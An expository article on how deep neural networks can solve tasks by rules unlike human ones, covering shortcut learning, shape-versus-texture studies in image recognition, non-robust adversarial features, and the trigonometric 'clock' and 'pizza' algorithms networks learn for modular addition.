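# How deep networks solve tasks by non-human rules, and how to tell before using them as proxies

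## What it means for a network to solve a task differently from people

Deep neural networks now match or exceed people on many tasks, such as naming the objects in photographs and playing Go. A network that scores as well as people may still reach its answers by a different rule, and the difference won't show up on a test where both rules give the same answer for every input. This difference matters to engineers, who need to know whether a network will keep working when conditions change, and to psychologists, some of whom want to use networks as evidence about the human mind.

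A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. A training program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The final weights produce good answers on the examples, but no one wrote the rule they carry out by hand, and it is often hard to work out what that rule is.

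### A star, a moon and two rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the training pictures correctly by either shape or position.

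| Picture | In the training data? | Answer by shape | Answer by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star at top right or bottom left | Yes | Star | Star |
| Moon at top left or bottom right | Yes | Moon | Moon |
| Star at top left or bottom right | No | Star | Moon |
| Moon at top right or bottom left | No | Moon | Star |

For a star at the top left, the shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon". People typically go by shape. The network did very well on new pictures with the old arrangement, which are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. When the researchers controlled for location, using out-of-distribution pictures from a different source, the network did no better than guessing. A pure position rule would also do no better than guessing on a test set where each shape appears equally often in each corner, because it would be right for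 only half of the arrangements.

Two shapes and four corners make eight kinds of picture, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight kinds with two labels. The training data fix the labels of only four kinds, so 2⁴ = 16 rules make no training errors, including the shape rule and the position rule. A million more pictures from the same source would not rule out any of the 16. Real images have many more properties than shape and corner, so even more rules can fit them. Even in this toy case, Geirhos and colleagues point out that counting white pixels also fits the training data, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

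Inductive bias is whatever, besides the data, determines which rule a learner ends up with when several fit equally well. Position and shape both fit the data here, but a network's architecture can affect which one it learns. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account that three of the same researchers published in The Gradient in 2020, is therefore a bit too strong in saying that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer one. The network they trained was fully connected (every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before), and it learned position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every place in a picture, could not have done so because of its design, as they note in the paper itself. The error measure and the training procedure are also sources of inductive bias. People have an inductive bias too, and in this case it favours shape.

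### Shortcuts, heuristics and systematic solutions

In the star-and-moon task, shape is the intended rule, meaning the rule that the designers expect a solver to use, which is usually the one people use. Nothing in the training pictures marks it as intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Relative to that intention, the position rule is a shortcut, a learned rule that succeeds on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work. An overfitted rule, by contrast, works on the training examples but fails on fresh ones from the same source. Ordinary testing uses such fresh examples, so it exposes overfitting but not shortcuts.

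The best-known real example from Geirhos and colleagues is a network that detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and a hospital's usual rate of pneumonia is enough for a fairly good guess. Geirhos and colleagues also recount a story, from a private communication, about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The experimenters thought the rats could see subtle differences in colour, until they controlled for smell and the apparent ability disappeared. They had assumed that an animal must use sight to do something a person could do by sight. Geirhos and colleagues call the corresponding error about networks the "same strategy assumption".

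Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) strictly defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every input in the training domain and has a shorter description. Suppose the task is to accept strings with a block of 0s followed by a block of 1s of the same length, such as 000111. If the training set contains only two such strings, a list of those two can be shorter than the general rule. A learner that looks for the shortest fitting rule may then choose the list, which wrongly rejects every longer string of this form. This definition is narrower than the one by Geirhos and colleagues, which considers only where a rule works and where it fails, not how long it is. The broader definition is more useful for comparing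 networks with people, since nobody can measure the length of a rule inside a large network with any confidence.

A network can also use a shortcut and still pass a new test. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) proves this for a simple mathematical model with one reliable cue and one cue whose link to the right answer varies between sources of data. The same trained solution can work on one unfamiliar source and fail on another. In the star-and-moon task, a test set with redrawn stars in their old corners would not show whether the network was using the position rule.

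A heuristic solution is a cue, or a collection of partial rules, that gives right answers for part of a task's inputs. A systematic solution is a single procedure that works the same way for all of them, whether or not people use it. The position rule is a single procedure, but it is heuristic because it solves only four of the eight kinds of picture. A collection of partial rules may cover nearly every input a solver encounters, in which case the score will hardly show that the solution is heuristic.

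A non-human method can still be correct. A computer's processor adds whole numbers in binary, which is not how people learn to add at school, but it makes no mistakes within the range of numbers it can store. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a network that had learned a general algorithm for addition would be competent at addition even if the algorithm were "distinctly non-human". A network that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be, because the table is useless for any sum it does not contain. They call the habit of treating any difference in strategy as proof that a solution lacks generality mechanistic chauvinism.

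If a task has few enough inputs, a lookup table can hold the correct answer to every one, and no test of its answers can distinguish it from an algorithm. The only way left to tell them apart is mechanistic analysis, the study of a network's internal activations and weights to find the computation it carries out.

"Systematic" here means rule-like, but it has a different meaning in a long debate about the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from the fact that certain human abilities come in linked sets. For example, a person who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and vice versa. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether neural networks can explain why linked abilities always occur together, which requires more than reproducing the pattern. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas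 (2026) argue that networks still have not met that demand.

### Language models

Many of the networks that researchers compare with people work on text. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with attention layers that compute how much information each position in a sequence takes in from the others. This lets the network treat "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings". Transformers also handle other sequences, such as moves in a board game or the positions of a planet.

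Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the network's weights, whereas typing an instruction into a chat window does not. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe the usual recipe as fine-tuning on selected worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards answers it can check, as in mathematics. The number of intermediate tokens matters a good deal, because the same model can fail a problem under a low token limit and solve it under a higher one.

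### Performance and competence

That last fact shows why a failed test need not mean a missing ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands. When a network is tested, its performance is its score, and its competence is the general ability that the test is meant to measure.

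A network can match a human score by working differently from people, as with the stars and moons, or it can have much the same ability as people but score lower because the test also demands something unrelated. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found a case of the second kind, which Millière and Rathkopf retell. Language models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", than when the probabilities they assign to the two sentences are compared directly. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar as well as sensitivity to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example of a model that cannot produce the answer format of a test about other people's false beliefs but may still show the relevant competence in its probabilities.

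Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models almost only to discount their successes. The complaint is fair, but an appeal to hidden competence could also excuse any failure. Researchers can test such an appeal by removing the suspected obstacle and looking again. Firestone gives the example of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, whose vocal tract might have explained why he did not learn to speak. Researchers raised him with American Sign Language instead. He picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, so it is much safer to conclude that he lacked the ability itself.

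"Human level" on a leaderboard is also a measure of performance, by particular people under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract grid puzzles, warns that its averages reflect what a paid online worker typically does at a given rate of pay. Paying only for correct answers or setting stricter time limits might have produced different figures.

An average score also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose the star-and-moon task has three test sets: fresh pictures of the old kind, pictures with position scrambled, and pictures with size scrambled. A solver that uses only position would score 100, 50 and 100 per cent, and one that counts white pixels would score 100, 100 and 50. Both average 83 per cent, but they differ in their generalisation profile, the pattern of successes and errors across kinds of new input. Networks do generalise beyond their training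 data, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, but often in ways that make little sense to people. For example, standard networks label a pattern of brown curves "guitar" with high certainty. Coping with new inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network follows a human rule, because a network that did would also fail where people fail.

### Three uses as a proxy

How much a difference in rules matters depends on what someone wants from the network. It causes problems mostly when people use the network, or its score, as a proxy, which is something they measure or use in place of the thing they care about.

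Cognitive scientists use networks as models of human cognition. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, argue for using deep networks to model behaviour in perceptual and cognitive tasks, but say such attempts are still at an early stage. Firestone describes the hope that networks could serve as a "model organism" for people, letting researchers run experiments that would be unethical or too costly with human beings. A non-human rule is a defect for this purpose even if it never gives a wrong answer, because the rule is what researchers are studying.

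Developers and buyers of AI systems use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, to measure abilities. For this purpose, a shortcut is a problem, but a non-human rule is not a problem in itself. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues remark, the aim may be to do better than the human rule. Psychologists call the match between a test and the ability it claims to measure construct validity, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* lists it among the requirements that recent work sets for tests of language models.

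Some researchers also use a language model in place of human participants, giving it the same questionnaire or choice task. They need the model to reproduce the distribution of answers that those people would have given, including mistakes and disagreements, under conditions that nobody has yet tried on people. A model that answered every item correctly would be a poor substitute for participants who make mistakes.

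## Recognising objects in photographs: texture, local shape and patterns people cannot see

The researchers chose both cues in the star-and-moon task, whereas photographs contain many that nobody chose. For example, a cat's outline, fur, colour and ears could each help a network to name it. The usual training set for object recognition is ImageNet, a database of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a network can do well on it in more than one way.

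Convolutional networks can classify many photographs without using the overall shape of the object. They could still classify pictures whose overall layout researchers had scrambled, and they did badly on line sketches. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so could not use the layout of the whole object, still had the right answer among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. These findings did not fit what many researchers had assumed, which was that the networks recognise objects by shape, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into parts such as wheels and then whole objects.

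### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" and the repainted one "Indian elephant".

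Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories, including cat, elephant, bottle and truck. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on an icon. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told them there was no right answer. All four networks had correctly classified every object and texture picture used to make the mixtures, so a network's answer could not simply reflect a failure to recognise one of those pictures.

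Geirhos and colleagues then considered only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of these answers, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, so they do not measure accuracy, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. When the researchers told another ten participants to ignore shape and click on the texture, the participants found it difficult to switch and still gave a substantial share of shape answers.

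To test whether the training data caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its surface no longer helps to identify it. The accuracy of the network limited to 9-pixel patches fell from 70 to 10 per cent when it was trained and tested on these stylised images, so the repainting had removed most of the useful local information. ResNet-50 made 81 per cent of its decisions by shape after training on the stylised images, compared with 22 per cent after training on the originals. It also coped better with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, though not with blur. The researchers concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet and not from the design of the networks.

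### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict test became the standard way to measure such biases, and texture bias became a common explanation of how networks differ from people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer had applied the texture to the background as well as the object, and a convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole image. The supposed textures also contained colours and small shapes; the bottle texture, for example, was a picture of many bottles side by side. People answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

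They also object to forcing a choice between shape and texture. A cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when the two disagree, but not how much it depends on either. Suppose a network could name 90 per cent of objects from shape alone and 95 per cent from texture alone. It might follow texture in every conflict, and so make no shape decisions in the test, yet lose little accuracy if texture were removed.

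Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They turned pictures grey to remove colour. To reduce texture, they smoothed away fine detail but kept strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling the tiles. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, or global shape, but can leave a part such as an ear or a wheel in one piece. A 6-by-6 grid cuts up the parts too, which disrupts local shape. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any picture, and they chose their answers from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

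The table gives each solver's accuracy after each change, as a percentage of its accuracy on the original pictures. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, ViT is a transformer for images, and CLIP is a ViT trained to match pictures with text.

| Solver | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
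| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the outline was broken up but lost nearly three quarters of it when the parts were broken up as well. It relied much more on recognisable parts than on their arrangement. The same architecture did far better with modern training, so convolution alone does not cause the weakness. Training does not fully explain it either, because EfficientNet, another convolutional network, did as badly as the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

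The evidence against reliance on texture is weaker than the table suggests. In checks by Burgert and colleagues, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the measured texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the measured shape, so networks were tested with much less shape than texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between tiles, and some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which could have prepared the newer networks for this test. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Their experiments with two cues removed at once are more convincing. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

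The cue a network relies on also depends on the pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it relied more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture. Texture is a sensible cue for categories such as fields and residential areas, which have no characteristic outline. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters were spread over a wider area to favour shape. The shape-favouring network was slightly better on sketches (57.6 against 54.5 per cent) but much worse on dog breeds (45.0 against 71.5 per cent), presumably because breeds differ so much in their coats. Sawada and colleagues describe texture bias as inherent to convolution, which is hard to reconcile with how much ResNet-50 changed when only its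 training changed.

### Outlines, shading and what remains of the texture claim

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided the painted backgrounds by using computer models of objects. They rendered 100 models in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones, each from twelve angles on a black background. They gave every view each of 100 textures, so that an elephant might have the surface of a butterfly. One set of 120,000 images kept the shading and shadows that reveal an object's three-dimensional shape, while a matching set showed only flat, textured silhouettes.

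On the flat silhouettes, people who were told to name the shape were correct on 87 per cent of trials. In a separate block of trials, they were told to name the texture and were correct on 56 per cent. Five networks (three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN) averaged 35 per cent by shape and 27 per cent by texture, but their test was different, because each network gave a single answer per image with no instruction about which cue to use.

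Cutler and colleagues reply that the difference in instructions cannot explain the gap. Even if every texture answer counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would average only 61 per cent, and none of the five would match people. This is a good reply to the objection about instructions, but it also means that well over a third of the networks' answers matched neither shape nor texture. Some of the gap may arise because the networks were trained on photographs, while the test images showed oddly textured objects on black backgrounds.

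The researchers also fine-tuned only ViT's last layer to classify the shaded images by shape, and its accuracy rose from 62 to 97.7 per cent. The earlier layers must therefore have been extracting the shape information needed already, and the original score understated what the network could do with it. But all the images came from the same 100 object models, so the result does not show that ViT would do as well on new objects.

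By the measure from the 2018 study, the five networks made 56 per cent of their decisions by shape on flat silhouettes and 70 per cent on shaded images. Even the ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training made 56 per cent by shape on the silhouettes, compared with 22 per cent in 2018. One likely reason is that the texture now covered only the object. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with textured silhouettes. Adding stylised images to ResNet-50's training raised its share of shape decisions only from 56 to 58 per cent, compared with a rise from 22 to 81 per cent in the 2018 study. The two increases are not strictly comparable, because the network that reached 81 per cent had trained only on stylised images.

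Shading also helped people only at unusual viewing angles, where it raised their accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent. At familiar angles they scored 95 per cent with or without it. The networks gained from shading at both, but more at familiar angles (12 percentage points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, which helps most when the outline is uninformative, while networks use it as another surface pattern.

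Misleading surfaces impair recognition more in networks than in people, and some convolutional networks depend heavily on small intact parts. The evidence no longer supports the claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture because of their design. The gap between networks and people is smaller for some current models. CLIP stayed within about three points of people after every change in the table, but similar average losses do not show that it makes mistakes on the same pictures as people, which researchers measure separately as error consistency.

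### A visible feature that people ignore

All these tests compare solvers that have already learned to recognise ordinary objects. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, instead taught people and networks to recognise new objects, so the researchers could control how useful each cue was. Each image contained small coloured patches lined up into five bars, whose arrangement formed a shape. There were five categories, so random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time. Each category had its own shape and a second distinguishing feature. Depending on the experiment, this was a patch of a certain colour at a certain place, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

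Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. In each of 300 training trials, they saw an image for one second, chose a category and found out whether they were right. Test trials without feedback then showed which cue they had learned. In conflict trials, the shape came from one category and the second feature from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape.

| Cue the solver has learned | Both cues agree | Cues conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
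|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| Second feature | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |

In one version of each experiment, shape and the second feature both predicted the category on every training trial. In the other, the second feature still always predicted it, but shape did so on only 80 per cent of trials because the bars in the remaining images were scattered at random. Relying on shape in that version was less accurate than relying on the second feature.

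When the second feature was patch location, bar colour or patch size, people relied on shape even when it was less reliable (top row of the table). Given only the second feature, they scored between 18 and 24 per cent, no better than guessing. ResNet-50 relied more on the second feature when the two were equally reliable, and almost entirely on it when it was more reliable. People relied less on shape when the second feature was the colour of the whole figure. When colour was as reliable as shape, 13 of the 25 participants relied on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was more reliable, only 7 relied on shape.

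Neither poor eyesight nor competition from shape explains the result. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch, then a blank screen, then a second image, and clicked where the patch had been. Their typical error was a quarter of a patch's width. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape cue, people learned whole-figure colour almost perfectly (98.7 per cent) and patch size partly (52.4 per cent), but they were still guessing with bar colour (21.5 per cent) and patch location (17.5 per cent), whereas the network learned all four.

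The researchers then told new participants which feature to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the pay. When the feature was patch location or bar colour, participants still did no better than chance. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloads working memory. To discover which bar colour matters, for example, a person may have to remember five colours from one image and compare them with those in earlier images of the same category. So "feature blindness" means failing to learn from a visible feature.

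This limits what we can learn about people's shape bias from a network's. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and in one version they froze the weights in 49 of its 50 layers. The network still relied on the second feature when that was the better predictor, whereas people in the same situation kept relying on shape. A network meant to model human object recognition would need to ignore what people ignore, even if that lowered its score.

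The comparison was somewhat uneven. Participants had a lifetime of experience in which shape was useful and only 300 training trials, while the network trained on 2,000 images until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch to patch size with much more practice. But training length is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the network favoured the second feature from the start.

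Networks favour the simpler surface cue even without earlier training on photographs. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks from scratch on pictures of single objects. In one set, horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones were green or magenta. The standard networks, including VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers, learned the colours. They did no better than guessing on grey rectangles, and when the researchers swapped the colours between the classes, the networks were wrong almost every time. Small convolutional networks also relied on colour when it was available, even though they could learn the same shapes almost perfectly when it was absent. Jarvers and Neumann attribute this preference to how training combines weight changes from many images.

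### Training on labels that look wrong

Networks can also learn predictive features that people do not notice. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. The change can be too slight for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the resulting errors come from patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. Many researchers had treated such errors as flukes.

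Their definitions make this precise for two classes, such as cats and dogs, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that f tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed small change to each image:

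E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Here E means the average over all images, and δ is the small change. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this stricter condition. Suppose a faint pattern averages +0.5 in cats and −0.5 in dogs, so that y·f(x) averages 0.5 for both. If an invisible change can shift the pattern by 1 in either direction, the adversary can lower that average to −0.5, and the feature then indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

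Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people, to test whether networks could learn from non-robust features alone. For example, they might change a photograph of a dog very slightly, until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat", although a person would still clearly see a dog. They altered the entire training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels.

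They chose the new labels in two ways. In the random version, the new label could be any class, so what people see in a picture is almost no help in predicting its label. In the fixed version, every picture in a class received the same new label, so all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "ship". The table shows how often the new networks classified ordinary photographs correctly, using CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a reduced version of ImageNet.

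| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version gives the clearest argument. A network that learned what people see in the training images would call an ordinary dog "cat" and get the test wrong. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The trained network was right 43.7 per cent of the time, so it must have learned something from the images labelled "cat" that also occurs in photographs of real cats. Those training images showed dogs, and only the slight change tied them to real cats. Real cat photographs must therefore contain the pattern the change added, and the first network must have learned it from ordinary photographs.

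Chance patterns in the first network's training data cannot explain this, because they would not help a different network classify new photographs. In the random version, a little visible information might have leaked into the labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh that found a small leakage effect. Leakage cannot explain the result in the fixed version, where visible information leads to wrong answers.

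The same patterns also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by such alterations when trained on ordinary data instead, as expected if different networks pick up similar patterns. But not every adversarial perturbation works this way, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network without helping another one learn.

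The experiment shows that some useful patterns do not change what people call a picture, but the patterns could still affect people in subtler ways. A more sensitive test would be to ask people which of two altered pictures of the same dog looks more like a cat, since a slight influence might affect that choice without making anyone call the dog a cat.

These patterns count as shortcuts because networks that rely on them fail on altered photographs that people still recognise. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that, while a network relies on such patterns, explaining its decision by ears and tails may make sense to people but will leave out part of what the network used.

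## Addition: sines, cosines and many partial rules

Everyone agrees on the rules of addition, unlike the rule people use to recognise a cat, which nobody can write down exactly, so researchers who analyse a network that adds can say exactly where its method differs from the one taught in school. The small networks in these studies learned a strange method that gives correct answers. Language models use a looser mixture of methods, and researchers still disagree about how to describe it.

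### Numbers as angles

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Modulo 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. The obvious method for a person is to add as usual and subtract the modulus if the sum is equal to or greater than it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network received each number as a separate symbol with no indication of its size, so at the start 5 was no more like 4 than like 90. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the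 training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the wrap-around happens automatically because a full turn leads back to the starting point. The network gets the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two identities that students learn in trigonometry:

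cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens only when c equals a + b after wrapping, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Here is 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. Each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. Apart from rounding, these are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle, so the answer is 2. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates for this frequency and for two others.

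| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers come fairly close. These wrong answers vary with the frequency, so adding the scores from several frequencies leaves the right answer far ahead. This matters more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, the best wrong answer for a single frequency scores 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a tiny inaccuracy in the network could put the wrong answer first. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer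 would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. The network's representation of the numbers could have contained 56 frequencies, but only six were at all strong, and the later layers used five of them. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with one adjustable weight each, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million output scores. In the middle of the network, 433 of the 512 units each closely matched a formula with a single frequency.

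A network could contain such patterns without using them, so the removal experiments matter most. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss (the error measure that training reduces), and removing all five reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers replaced the values of the 433 units with values calculated from the formulas, accuracy did not change, which would be hard to explain if the network were using a different method.

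In the terms used for the star-and-moon task, this solution is systematic, because one procedure covers every pair of numbers. It is also non-human, because although turning a dial is a familiar idea, people don't multiply sines to add hours on a clock.

The lookup table and the trigonometric method fit the training sums equally well, so the data alone cannot explain why the network changed from one to the other. Nanda and colleagues trace the change to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the table does. It began to form after about 1,400 passes, but the test score stayed poor for thousands of passes and so did not reveal it. The score jumped only once weight decay was clearing away the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised, so the inductive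 bias that led to a general rule came from the training procedure.

### A second algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the clock. A slightly different network, with its attention fixed to give every position the same weight, learned another method, which they called the pizza.

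The pizza method also starts by placing the numbers around a circle, but then it averages the two points to get their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of the third lies on the opposite side, towards 8. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

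The midpoint's angle is only half the angle the network needs, and it may point the opposite way. The network solves both problems by taking absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ordinary network units, which typically turn negative inputs into zero. The clock has to multiply values from the two numbers together, which attention makes possible. The pizza's scores are roughly:

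|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the first part is 0.90, so it barely changes the scores. For 5 + 1 it is 0.22, so the right answer scores 0.22 and the next-best answers score 0.14, and a small error could reverse their order. The method fails completely when the two numbers are exactly opposite each other. On the twelve-hour dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the method cannot tell them apart. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, although some pairs come close. The pizza network compensated by using several circles, each unreliable for different pairs. One circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8 per cent of sums, and all six together gave it for every sum.

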